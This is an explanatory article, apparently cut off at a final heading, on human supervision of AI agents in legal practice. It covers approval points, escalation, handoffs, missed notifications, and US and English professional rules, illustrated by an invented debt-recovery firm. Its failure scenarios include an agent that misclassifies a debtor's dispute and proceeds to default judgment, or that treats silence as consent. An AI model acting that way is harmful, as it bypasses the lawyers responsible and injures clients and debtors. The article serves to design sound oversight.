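# Human supervision of AI agents in legal practice: approval, escalation, handoff and missed notifications

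## What legal agents do and what it means to supervise them

A legal agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps of legal work towards a goal, using tools such as email, a document store or a court's online portal. Law firms and in-house legal departments use agents to review contracts, draft court papers and chase debts. A lawyer is still responsible for the result. Supervising an agent therefore means deciding in advance where it must wait for a person and making sure that someone then looks at its work.

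### From chatbot to agent

Suppose a café company owes a flour supplier £6,400 and has stopped returning calls, so the supplier goes to a firm of solicitors.

A solicitor using a chatbot pastes in an unpaid invoice and asks for a letter before action, the formal demand that precedes a claim. The solicitor corrects the draft, sends it and makes a diary note. Three weeks later, the debtor still has not paid, so the solicitor returns to the chatbot and asks for particulars of claim, the document that sets out what the debtor owes and why. The chatbot does nothing between the two requests. It cannot send anything itself, so everything that leaves the office goes through the solicitor.

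*Where agentic AI is gaining ground in legal practice* (Bryant, 2026) describes an agent as interpreting an objective, breaking it into steps, selecting tools and taking actions, unlike a chatbot, which responds to one query at a time. The solicitor states the objective once. At intake the agent opens the invoice and the contract, extracts the parties, the sum and the due date, and works out the interest. It drafts the letter before action from the firm's template, emails it and monitors the inbox. When the deadline in the letter passes, it completes the claim form, drafts the particulars and files both through the court's portal. If the café company does not respond to the claim in time, the agent applies for default judgment, which a court can give without a trial.

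Garfield, a law firm in England that works through AI, already does something close to this to recover debts of up to £10,000. Its system can write letters before action, draft claim forms and particulars, and apply for default judgments, according to Computer Weekly. Clients had started more than 600 claims on it by the time Slaughter and May published *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. In the United States, Clio sells the watching stage separately, as a court-filing monitor that adds deadlines and next steps to a law firm's matter records.

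Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake can carry through to the later ones. If the agent misreads the due date at intake, the wrong date goes into the letter, the interest calculation and the claim form, and a solicitor who checks only the claim form will find that it agrees with everything else on the file. Meyers and Adler (2026), writing from inside the American firm Akerman, argue in *Who supervises the system?* that lawyers now supervise a system of delegated decisions rather than an answer. That seems right for the flour debt, where the claim form depends on a dozen small choices, any of which could be wrong.

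### The vocabulary of a stop

An *approval point* is a step, known in advance, at which the agent must wait for a person's consent every time, whether or not the agent is uncertain. If the firm rules that a solicitor must consent before any claim form goes to court, filing is an approval point. Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026) describes a commercial example from Mixus, a company whose agents work by email. Mixus uses what it calls deterministic gates, which hold back an output until a person signs it off, and some of its client firms require at least one partner to approve AI work before it reaches a client.

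An *escalation* is an unscheduled stop. The café company writes back that it paid £2,000 in March and attaches the bank's confirmation. The firm has told the agent to stop whenever a debtor disputes the amount, so this reply triggers an escalation.

The matter now passes to a solicitor. A *handoff* is the transfer of a task between agent and person, in either direction, with its context and the responsibility for the next step. The *handoff record* is the information passed on with the task, which here includes the debtor's email, the bank's confirmation, the invoice and any deadline for the firm to act. Another handoff takes place when the solicitor reduces the claim to £4,400 and tells the agent to carry on.

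A *notification* is a message telling the solicitor that the matter is waiting. Someone can read "Matter 212 needs you" on a phone and never open the matter. An *acknowledgement* is a deliberate act by which a named person accepts the item, such as pressing a button marked "I have this". A log showing only that the message was sent and delivered and the matter opened does not record an acknowledgement. The item stays in the *review queue*, the list of work waiting for a person, until somebody makes a decision on it.

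The *supervising lawyer* is the licensed lawyer who is professionally responsible for what the agent does on a matter. The *reviewer* is whoever examines a particular piece of the agent's work, and may be the supervising lawyer or a colleague. The person who approves a step may not be the one responsible for it. Garfield's system, for example, takes a step only where the client has approved it, yet the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) holds named solicitors responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The firm's listing in an accounting-software store, Xero's *Garfield* (2026), advertises "No solicitor needed", which may be how it feels to the client, but solicitors are still responsible for the work.

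### Where current products stop

Harvey sells an AI system to law firms and legal departments, and its Assistant takes on long tasks. According to Harvey's *Working on Complex Tasks in Assistant* (2026), Assistant provides a plan only if the user asks for one, and the user can then edit or approve it before work begins. If Assistant finds something ambiguous during the task, it pauses to ask a question, which the user can answer or skip, leaving the choice to Assistant. In a side panel, a gold dot marks a task that needs input and a blue dot marks one that is ready for review. Users can close Harvey while a task runs and request an email through "Notify Me", but that email reports that the task is complete, so it doesn't help when Assistant has paused with a question.

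*Two Types of Legal Work. One Agentic Platform* (Ingraham, 2026), a Harvey marketing piece, describes firmer supervision than the help page does. The lawyer reviews the plan before execution, and the agent logs lower-stakes decisions but pauses for anything that falls outside the playbook (the firm's written negotiating positions) or materially changes the direction of the work. Harvey's product page, *Delegate the Work. Own the Judgment*, is closer to the help page, since it lets a user either run a task end to end or approve the plan first. A firm configuring the product should go by the help page. It describes a plan that the user can skip and a mid-task question that appears only if the software detects an ambiguity, so neither is an approval point.

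Thomson Reuters, which publishes the Westlaw legal database, put CoCounsel Legal on general sale in the United States in August 2026. It expected to offer the product in the United Kingdom later that year (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The product's clearest pauses for human review are in its tool for writing court briefs. The litigator works in stages, reviews and selects the suggested arguments, and finally reviews and confirms the output, according to *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (Thomson Reuters, 2026). For other work, according to the same notes, the user describes a matter and the product develops an approach, goes through the steps and links every citation for the user to check, so the human check comes mostly at the end.

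Microsoft's Legal Agent edits documents using tracked changes. Its documentation, *Legal Agent*, tells users to review all edits before approving them, but lets them apply suggestions either one at a time or across the whole document. It also warns that the agent can produce fluent text that is legally wrong, and that by default its recommendations may not reflect the law of the relevant jurisdiction. An English solicitor who accepts forty edits with one click has technically approved each of them, even if she hasn't checked them against English law.

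The AI developer Anthropic describes much the same working pattern for its desktop agent in *Claude for the legal industry* (2026). Anthropic says the agent can run for minutes or hours, a lawyer reviews the output when it finishes, and lawyers approve outputs before anything moves to the next step. All of these accounts are makers' descriptions of how their products should behave, and none measures how often an agent stops when it should. They also mostly concern work that ends as a document on a lawyer's screen. A debt-recovery agent that sends its own letters and files its own claims needs a different kind of stop, at the point of sending.

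### Approving, watching, or checking afterwards

A person can approve each of the agent's actions before it takes effect, or watch the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong. Or the firm can set limits beforehand, let the agent act within them, and check some of the results later.

People use the popular labels for these arrangements inconsistently, so it is safer to say what the person does and when. Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey defined three labels at a London conference in September 2026, as Mondaq reported. A "human in command" must sign off before the agent takes any binding action. A "human in the loop" shares the decision and can redirect the agent while it works. A "human on the loop" supervises a repeatable task and steps in when needed. But Elliot Katz, who runs Mixus, uses "human in the loop" for a system of required sign-offs, which Shah would presumably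 call "human in command".

The timing of supervision matters because it determines what the supervisor can still prevent. If someone must approve the letter to the café company, they see it before it is sent. If someone watches the agent work, the letter goes out unless they stop it in time. If someone checks later, the debtor has already read the letter, though the firm can still apologise, correct it and fix the template.

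Garfield started with close supervision and planned to relax it. Its co-founder Phillip Young, a lawyer, said in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that he was tracking live claims and watching all the documents the system generated. Once confident, he meant to move to "risk-based sampling", which means checking a portion of the output chosen by risk. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Garfield Law*, the hosts introduce Young as reviewing all the platform's outputs. The client's consent to each step is a separate safeguard, but it is weaker on points of law because a small business owner is poorly placed to spot a defect in particulars of claim.

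Limits can also govern who may put an agent to work. According to Harvey's *Release Notes* (2026), lawyers can use a custom agent as soon as they save it, and an administrator must approve it only at the levels of sharing that the firm chooses. Depending on the firm's choice, a lawyer could therefore use a badly designed agent that no one else has seen.

Shah expected that in most live use over the following six to twelve months, a person would still approve consequential actions or take part in the decision, and that more repeatable work would move to supervision over 24 to 36 months. This is only one consultant's forecast, but the pressure behind it is simple arithmetic and affects small firms immediately.

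### A firm with 600 matters

The firm in this example and its figures are invented. It recovers business debts in England and has 600 live matters, including the flour supplier's. Its agent takes 3,000 steps a week, an average of five per matter. Most are internal, such as reading an email, updating a balance or checking whether a deadline has passed. But 300 each send a document outside the firm. Of these documents, 100 are court filings and substantive letters, such as a reply to a debtor who disputes the sum, and 200 are standard letters, such as a payment reminder.

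Two solicitors each have ten hours a week for review, or 1,200 minutes in total. If they review every step the agent takes, they have 24 seconds per step. If they review only the outgoing documents, they have four minutes for each, and if they review only the filings and substantive letters, they have twelve. A solicitor can click "approve" in 24 seconds, but needs longer to compare a claim form with an invoice, a contract and a bank confirmation.

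### Four ways it goes wrong

In the earlier example of the café company's email about the £2,000, there are four separate ways the firm could end up with a judgment for £6,400 when the debtor owes £4,400.

The agent might not stop, but instead file the email as a routine refusal to pay and carry on to default judgment. Walker's *Governing agentic AI in legal practice* contrasts a model that only drafts a contract clause wrongly with an agent that also updates the contract and emails it to the client. A lawyer still reviews the model's draft before the client sees it, but the agent has removed that chance. People can cause the same failure by skipping a question the agent asks them.

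The agent may stop and hand the matter over, but leave out information the solicitor needs. For example, it may write "debtor disputes amount" and omit the bank's confirmation. The solicitor then sees only a bare denial of the kind debtors send every day and, reasonably given that information, tells the agent to proceed. Even good summaries and selections carry this risk. Harvey (2026) describes an agent that works through a batch of contracts overnight, picks out the agreements that need attention and opens the next step for the lawyer responsible for it. A lawyer who reads only those agreements relies on the agent's judgement about the rest.

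Even when the record is complete, the request may go unseen because the notification went to a solicitor who is on leave or arrived among sixty others. The agent may then wait, which stalls the claim and can let a deadline pass, or go ahead after a set time, taking silence as consent. Which it does depends on a setting that the firm may never have thought about. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises designers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* to provide a route to someone else when the primary reviewer is unavailable.

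Finally, the reviewer may miss an error in plain view. The claim form is tidy and the interest adds up, so the solicitor approves it and misses the bank's confirmation, which is the fourth attachment. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. At the Stanford session on Mixus, an audience member argued that overloaded people rubber-stamp and asked Katz how the system could make reviewers show that they understood what they were approving. Katz answered that a named person is on record as responsible, as an associate is today. That gives the reviewer a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them more time or show whether they really checked.

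AWS warns that sending every action through human review produces rubber-stamp approvals, so a firm that adds approval points everywhere to make sure the agent stops may end up handling fewer cases correctly. A case that needs a solicitor's judgement is handled correctly only if the agent stops, the record is complete, someone sees the request and the reviewer catches the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these happens in 95% of the cases that get that far. The firm then handles about 81% of these cases correctly. If the agent always stops, that rises to about 86%. But if the extra stops also tire the solicitors so that they catch only 85% of problems, it falls to about 77%, which is lower than before the firm added them.

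## What professional rules require of the supervising lawyer

The two solicitors in the invented firm cannot read everything their agent produces, so they need to know how much they must check. Lawyers in the United States and in England and Wales remain responsible for an agent's work, but the amount they must check varies. The State Bar of California expects a lawyer to review everything an agent produces. English law lets a solicitor check only a sample of a human assistant's routine work, but it is unsettled whether a solicitor may do the same with software.

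### The American Model Rules and Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them, often with changes. Rule 5.1 concerns lawyers who manage a firm or supervise other lawyers. Rule 5.3 concerns help from people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals. Both rules require reasonable efforts, as ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability* emphasises, so a supervisor does not have to guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

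Rule 5.3 requires managing partners to make reasonable efforts to set up suitable measures across the firm. A lawyer who directly supervises an assistant must make reasonable efforts to keep the assistant's conduct compatible with the lawyer's own duties. The lawyer is responsible for a particular breach by the assistant only if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and failed to act. If an agent files a claim for the wrong sum while its warning sits unread in a partner's inbox, the partner may have broken the rule by running a firm in which such warnings go unread, even without knowing about the error.

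It is less clear whether an agent counts as an assistant. In 2012, as Meyers and Adler recount, the ABA changed the last word of Rule 5.3's title from "Assistants" to "Assistance", and the rule's comments covered technology-enabled services. But the body of the rule still refers to a nonlawyer and to that person's conduct. This wording fits a company that stores a firm's documents online, since people run the company, but it is harder to apply to an agent that chooses for itself which document to send next.

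In its advisory Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, issued in July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee said that how much a lawyer should check AI output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not necessarily read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding its summaries accurate. The committee was stricter about court papers, expecting lawyers to review the output, including citations, and correct any errors before submission. It also told managers to set clear policies on AI use and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that staff comply with their professional duties.

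ACEDS cites the opinion in support of applying Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to agents. The extension is sensible, but the committee was writing about tools that generate content when a user prompts them. Its contract example concerns summaries that a lawyer will read and use, so it offers little support to a firm whose agent emails a letter to a debtor before any lawyer has seen it.

Some states have gone further on AI. Colorado's Supreme Court amended the state's rules of professional conduct for lawyers in January 2026, according to the *Colorado Lawyer* article *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). In October, the New York State Bar Association, which is voluntary and cannot bind the state's lawyers, adopted a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work in its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California's State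 Bar, which regulates lawyers there, has explicitly addressed AI agents.

### California: a lawyer approves every filing

In *Comments for the Rules of Professional Conduct*, the California Supreme Court's executive officer, Navarrete (2025), directed the State Bar to consider what lawyers needed to know about tools that plan and execute tasks with little or no human intervention. The State Bar of California responded in May with *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guidance explains existing duties and creates no new rule, but a lawyer who ignores it would struggle to defend themselves in a disciplinary hearing.

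The guidance is strictest about courts. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let an AI system file documents, communicate with the court or make representations autonomously. If the flour supplier's claim were in California, the agent could complete the court forms and prepare the filing, but a lawyer would have to approve it before it was filed, and the firm could not remove that step.

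Letters to the debtor raise a separate confidentiality problem. The State Bar of California says a lawyer must not deploy an agent that can autonomously send client information outside the firm without "appropriate safeguards and human review". Even a standard payment reminder names the client and the debt. The State Bar leaves unclear whether a person must review each reminder or can just approve the template, but the cautious reading is that a person must review each one.

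More broadly, the State Bar holds lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice and filings. This is much harder to apply to an agent than to a chatbot's draft. An agent's outputs might be only the documents that leave the office, or they might include every internal decision, and the invented firm's solicitors have no time to review all of those. Elsewhere the State Bar refers to outputs "used in providing legal services", which supports the narrower reading, but the word "decisions" supports the wider one. There is also a practical reason for the wider reading, because an internal decision to class the café company's email as a routine refusal to pay could do more harm than a badly worded letter.

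The State Bar also expects more oversight as the agent gains autonomy. Before using an agent, a lawyer should understand when it can act without a prompt, what data it can reach and how it commonly fails. The lawyer should limit its access to the firm's email and client files, and reassess the agent periodically because suppliers update their models. A junior lawyer cannot rely on a partner's instruction to justify using the agent in a way that breaches the junior's own duties, so a junior told to click "approve" on a pile of filings must still judge them independently.

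The State Bar of California states in a footnote that the duty to supervise an agent comes from the duty of competence under Rule 1.1. Its guidance on Rules 5.1 and 5.3 concerns the people who use the technology. The State Bar has therefore required lawyers to supervise agents without treating the agents as nonlawyer assistants.

### California's unfinished comments and its new statute

The State Bar's ethics committee has also proposed new wording for the comments on six existing rules. It chose this over a separate AI rule, as LawNext reported in *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The March 2026 draft, which Backer (2026) reproduced, would have required a lawyer using AI to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment". After public comment, the committee changed this in June to a duty to exercise professional judgement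 over "all aspects" of the AI use, including inputs and outputs. It kept an express duty to verify the legal authorities a lawyer cites.

The second comment period closed on 6 August 2026, and no later step appears to be public, so the comments remain proposals. According to *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), the committee intended to take them to the State Bar's board, and the California Supreme Court would have to adopt any change.

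Morris (2026), a Los Angeles lawyer, objected in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* that "all aspects" could mean too much or too little. Read literally, it might oblige a lawyer to reconstruct computations that nobody can inspect. Lawyers who took it to mean only the final document could miss a decision made halfway through. Morris proposed limiting the duty to material aspects and matching the review to the agent's autonomy, how traceable its sources are and the harm an error could cause. That would suit the debt-recovery firm better, because it would direct attention to the decision about the £2,000 payment rather than the updating of a balance.

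California Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It provides that an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI and must take reasonable steps to verify its outputs. The responsible attorney must also personally verify every citation in a court filing, regardless of who or what supplied it. The statute does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law", according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers' Use Of Generative AI* (2026), so it leaves open how much of a matter an agent may handle. The version sent to the governor also required attorneys to tell the court when they had used generative AI on a document, according to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026).

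### *Mazur* and the work a solicitor can delegate

In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the conduct of litigation to authorised people such as solicitors. Anyone else who conducts litigation commits an offence, though they have a defence if they could not reasonably have known they were committing it. Firms had long left routine claims to clerks and paralegals. In 2025 a High Court judge cast doubt on that practice by ruling that unauthorised staff could assist a solicitor with litigation but could not conduct it under the solicitor's supervision.

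The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026). Sir Colin Birss explained that the "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and that to "carry on" the conduct means to direct and control those tasks and take responsibility for them. A paralegal may therefore perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, provided the solicitor keeps the responsibility. In law, the solicitor is then the person carrying on the conduct of litigation.

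Much of the argument was about prior approval. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor had to approve the documents before every claim began, even if the time limit was about to expire and the solicitor was unreachable. The SRA accepted an exception for work such as simple debt claims, where, with rigorous controls in place, a solicitor might not see every document before it went out. The Law Society then adopted that position. The Court of Appeal held that the Act did not require as much prior approval as either body wanted. Some work would need prior approval, but for routine work it might be enough for the solicitor to meet regularly with the paralegal and sample the files. The court left the details to the regulators.

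In the agent's work on the flour debt, issuing and serving the claim form count as conducting litigation. The letter before action probably doesn't, because the court thought that work before a claim, and correspondence with the opponent, were unlikely to count. The court declined to give a complete list. The distinction matters for the criminal offence, but much less for supervision, because the SRA requires solicitors to supervise all the legal services they provide.

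### The SRA's guidance on supervision

After *Mazur*, the SRA revised its advice. *Effective supervision*, dated June 2026, sets no fixed ratio of staff to supervisors and no percentage of files to check. A firm should consider how badly a mistake could hurt the client, how much judgement the work needs, how experienced the worker is and how much time the supervisor has. If the risk is high, the supervisor might need some awareness of every file. If the work is broadly low-risk and standardised, a small sample might be reasonable.

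The SRA adds that such a sample should include work the supervisee did not ask the supervisor to look at. This is essential with an agent, because a solicitor who sees only the matters it escalates will never find the ones where it should have stopped but didn't.

The SRA is also concerned about how many people one supervisor oversees. In one of its fictional cases, a solicitor with a full caseload supervises ten paralegals and looks at their work every few months, which the SRA would not accept as effective supervision. Counting people would mislead a firm that has one agent handling all 600 matters. The firm would do better to compare the number of decisions that need judgement with the hours its solicitors have.

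The SRA's fictional enforcement cases describe failures that an agent could easily repeat. In one, six paralegals advise buyers of leasehold homes from a template. The developer changes its standard lease, nobody updates the template, and the partner in charge neither samples the advice nor investigates the first complaints. The error continues for more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. An agent that calculates interest from an outdated template would make the same kind of mistake, only faster.

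In the second case, twelve paralegals send identical claim letters to potential defendants. Some take account of the replies, but others just follow the process map. Their supervisor works three days a week, has a background in criminal litigation and discusses the cases only when someone asks a question. This firm receives a £30,000 fine. It hires three more full-time lawyers, retrains the paralegals on when to escalate, and has supervisors check randomly chosen live files from each paralegal every month. If the café company's bank confirmation went unread because the agent was following its process, the firm using the agent would have much the same problem.

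A solicitor can direct the work by giving instructions on each matter or by setting a standard process that requires staff to escalate anything unusual. The second method resembles how a firm would set up an agent. The SRA expects the firm to record why it chose its arrangements, and may take action over serious failures even if no client has suffered. Its short passage on AI requires appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement, with an authorised individual keeping ultimate responsibility, but leaves the firm to work out how much review is appropriate.

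In August, the SRA warned in *Misuse of AI* (2026) that solicitors who disregard the notice risk disciplinary action. It explained that solicitors remain accountable for the output of the AI they use because AI has no separate legal personality. Its main concerns were invented citations in court documents and confidential information in public AI tools. It also cited a 2025 High Court judgment in which the judges told lawyers to verify everything in their submissions, whatever tools they had used to draft them.

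### Can a firm treat an agent like a paralegal?

If a paralegal may issue a routine debt claim under a solicitor's supervision, a firm might conclude that an agent may too, and there is a good deal of support for this. The reasoning in *Mazur* depends on who keeps responsibility, and a solicitor can keep it whether a person or a program fills in the form. The SRA put its passage on AI in its general guidance on supervision, and its warning notice relies on the same paragraphs of its code of conduct. It had already authorised Garfield, whose named solicitors answer for everything the system produces.

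Supervisors also remain responsible when the person they supervise has more experience. In another fictional case, a solicitor three years into practice supervises a colleague with 20 years' experience who is not authorised, and the SRA advises that the solicitor is still responsible. The same would presumably apply to an agent that was better at debt law than its supervisor.

Still, the court was ruling on people. Lady Justice Andrews framed the question as whether the unauthorised person is in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual, and a program with no legal personality cannot act on anyone's behalf in that sense. A firm could reply that the agent is only a tool, so the solicitor is performing the task and no unauthorised person is involved. The court did accept that someone who performs a purely mechanical task, such as a postal worker delivering a claim form, is not conducting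 litigation. But deciding whether the café company's email disputes the debt is not purely mechanical. The court also approved sampling as a way to supervise a person to whom a solicitor has delegated work, so a solicitor who says that nobody else did the work cannot easily rely on that approval to explain why they never looked at it.

Supervising an agent also differs in practice from supervising a person. The SRA expects supervision to always include some direct discussion with the person doing the work. A solicitor can ask an agent why it treated an email as a refusal to pay, but its explanation may not match what led to the decision. The SRA can take action against an unauthorised person who takes over a case, but Meyers and Adler observe that an agent has no licence to lose.

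A supervisor can also rely more on a paralegal's good record than on an agent's when predicting next month's work, because the supplier may replace the agent's model before then. The twelve paralegals in the SRA's example made different mistakes, and some did the job properly, whereas a single agent with a faulty instruction might mishandle every similar email across all 600 matters. Checking a sample of files would soon reveal a fault that affected most of them, but it could easily miss one that appeared only when a debtor attached proof of part payment.

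It is safest to treat the supervision a paralegal needs as the minimum for an AI agent. If the SRA would fault the way a firm supervises paralegals, the firm should not expect it to accept the same supervision for an agent. But the fact that the SRA accepts light supervision of an experienced paralegal is weak evidence that it would accept the same for an agent.

### May the lawyer check only a sample?

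| Source | Status | May a lawyer check only a sample? |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Advisory | Sometimes, after testing the tool on that kind of task, but not for court papers |
| State Bar of California | Guidance on existing duties | No, the lawyer reviews and approves all outputs |
| California's Senate Bill 574 | Statute, in force from January 2027 | Possibly for other outputs, under "reasonable steps", but not for citations in court filings |
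| Court of Appeal in *Mazur* | Binding ruling about people | Yes, for a person's routine work under proper supervision |
| SRA | Guidance the regulator considers in enforcement | Yes, for people's low-risk, standardised work; for AI, "appropriate" human review |

In England, the invented firm has a reasonable case for sampling the standard letters and spending nearly twelve minutes on each filing and substantive letter. On the cautious reading of California's rules, it would have to review every outgoing document, with four minutes for each. California's stricter standard could therefore mean less time checking each claim form, unless the firm hired more lawyers or gave the agent less to do. The SRA would be unlikely to accept a lack of staff as an excuse. When one of its fictional firms says it has too many high-risk files to check properly, the SRA replies that the firm should pay for enough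 supervision.

The English firm should be more cautious about checking only a sample of its claim forms. *Mazur* suggests that a solicitor could check a sample if experienced clerks prepared the forms. But no comparable ruling covers agents, and the judges' demand that lawyers verify all the content of their submissions weighs against sampling. Each claim form also needs a statement of truth, in which the client, or the solicitor on the client's behalf, confirms that the client believes the facts stated. Whoever signs the statement has to read the form to do so honestly, but a client such as a café owner's supplier may not notice that the interest runs from the wrong date. Until the SRA or a court says otherwise, a solicitor should read every claim form that an agent prepares.

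### Whether the existing duties are enough

Meyers and Adler think the American rules cover the AI tool but not the workflow. They argue that the profession designed its supervision rules for people and for tools with narrow functions, and that an agent is neither because it acts across a whole matter with an autonomy the Model Rules do not directly address. Morris similarly complains that California's proposed comments regulate the people who use AI but do not describe reasonable controls for a system that can act across several stages.

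Regulators mostly prefer applying existing rules to AI over writing new ones. Mohebbi and Brewer, reporting to the State Bar's board on behalf of its ethics committee, thought guidance and revised comments to the rules would be enough until AI raised problems that the existing rules could not handle. Further regulation might then be necessary, they said. The SRA holds that solicitors' existing obligations apply whatever tools they use, and it prefers to set the standard and let firms decide how to meet it.

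The SRA's examples partly support its position. The process at the firm with the identical letters continued after new information should have stopped it, and the ordinary duty to supervise was enough to justify a fine. There is no obvious reason why the result should differ if an agent had sent the letters. However, the warning notice focuses on invented citations and leaked confidences, which are mistakes lawyers make with chatbots, and includes no example of an agent that filed the wrong claim or ignored a reply.

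Existing duties therefore seem adequate for deciding who is to blame, but they are much less help to a solicitor who has to choose which of an agent's 3,000 weekly steps will wait for approval. California has decided this for court filings. For most other steps, the firm must decide and be able to justify its decision later.

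## Choosing which actions wait for a lawyer's approval

Before deciding which actions must wait for a solicitor, the debt-recovery firm needs a list of everything its agent can do, including things it has never done. An agent with a mailbox can send payment reminders, accept an offer, forward one client's papers to another or delete a message. The firm should therefore build the list from the agent's permissions in the mailbox, matter records, calendar, court portal and client account. "Sends email" is too broad an entry because it covers both sending a reminder and accepting an offer. Legal Reader's *Before a Legal AI Agent Files Anything, Require an Action Receipt* similarly treats sending a confidential attachment, signing a settlement letter and filing a court document as separate actions with different consequences.

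The list should also include decisions that produce no document, such as classing the café company's email as a routine refusal to pay.

### Four questions about each action

One test is whether the firm can undo the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Often an action can be undone only for a limited time. For example, a solicitor can restore a court deadline that the agent has wrongly moved, but only if someone notices before the deadline passes.

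*Does the action send a document to anyone outside the firm?* A debtor or a court may act on the document as soon as it arrives, and any confidential information in it will already have been disclosed.

*Does it involve legal judgement?* A workable test is whether two competent solicitors with the same file could reasonably disagree. They might disagree about the date from which interest runs, but not about multiplying the daily rate by the number of days.

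Some actions must wait because a rule requires a lawyer's decision, as California's ban on autonomous court filing does. These rules vary by jurisdiction, so the firm should record which jurisdiction it is considering.

A solicitor approves every action for which a rule requires a lawyer's decision, and every action that involves legal judgement and either leaves the firm or cannot be undone. The firm checks a sample of the actions that involve judgement but stay inside the firm and are easy to reverse, and of those that leave the firm but need no judgement. It only logs the rest. These criteria don't cover how much harm a mistake would do, so the firm should also require approval for any action where a single error would be serious.

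| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Does it leave the firm? | Legal judgement? | Does a rule require a lawyer's decision? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a balance after a payment | Yes | No | No | No | Log |
| Moving an internal meeting | Yes | No | No | No | Log |
| Summarising a file for a solicitor | Yes | No | Some | No | Sample |
| Classing a debtor's reply as routine or disputed | Until the agent acts on it | No | Yes | No | Sample |
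| Sending a standard payment reminder | No | Yes | No | Probably not in England | Sample |
| Changing a court deadline in the calendar | Until the deadline passes | No | Yes | No | Approve |
| Changing a letter template | Until the next letter goes out | Indirectly | Yes | No | Approve |
| Replying to a debtor who disputes the sum | No | Yes | Yes | Unsettled in England | Approve |
| Accepting an offer | No | Yes | Yes | The client must agree | Approve |
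| Filing a claim form | Not easily | Yes | Yes | Yes in California, unsettled in England | Approve |
| Moving client money | Not reliably | Yes | Sometimes | The firm must authorise withdrawals | Approve |

Strictly, a solicitor should approve the classification of every debtor's reply, because the agent may act on it within minutes. The table requires only a sample to be checked because a solicitor will see the matter again before anything goes to court, but this works only if the debtor's replies appear beside the document awaiting approval. Template changes need a lawyer's approval even when they look like harmless internal editing, because one bad edit could affect all 200 standard letters in a week. Lewis Silkin's *The rise of AI-generated work for legal teams* recommends that a lawyer review automated responses that need legal judgement before they go live. Reviewing the template first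 makes it reasonable to check only some of the letters later.

Other schemes are stricter about outgoing messages. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, recommends that a person approve every email an agent writes to a client, an opponent or a court before it is sent. IMDA also lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. A firm that reviews only a sample of its reminders takes a risk that both schemes would avoid, but its lawyers have more time for the documents that need thought.

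A firm can also bar the agent from some actions entirely. IMDA describes how the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It does not act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A law firm should not expect the same proportions, since resetting a colleague's password rarely affects an outsider. But it can likewise put some actions off limits by removing permissions the agent does not need, such as permission to delete documents permanently.

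### Where in the chain to stop

By the time a document is ready to leave the firm, which is the obvious point for approval, the agent may already have settled the facts and the strategy. A lawyer reading the claim form won't see a mistake made at intake or the options the agent rejected, such as offering the café company time to pay.

Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), a guest post by Rafael Patron, who writes about AI, gives the example of a partner who checks six citations in a research note, finds them all genuine and signs it off. The note could still misread the facts or apply the wrong legal test. Patron adds that a junior's draft usually shows where its author was unsure, through a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph, whereas an AI draft tends to read as finished. The State Bar of California is concerned that an agent's automated steps will shape strategic decisions that belong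 to the lawyer.

Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* describes a possible rule under which thorough verification of the final output would be enough for agentic work, without earlier review. That might be enough for a short document if the lawyer checked it against the invoice, the contract and the correspondence. But a solicitor who did this for every claim form would be repeating the agent's work, and would find a wrong sum only after the debtor had received a letter demanding it, when the mistake is hardest to correct.

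For the flour debt, the firm can make the agent stop early for approval by treating the letter before action as a substantive letter. This letter is the first document to state who owes what and why, so the solicitor approves it with the invoice and contract open and decides whether a claim is the right course. The two later approvals have different purposes. At the claim form, the solicitor mainly checks what has changed since the letter and whether the form matches the agreed facts. Before the application for default judgment, the important check is whether the debtor has said or paid anything.

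Some evidence suggests that people are more willing to disagree with a plan before work starts than with individual steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. The gap doesn't measure how many errors people catch, because programmers may reject plans for reasons of taste and most of the individual requests are probably safe.

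### An instruction to wait and a technical block

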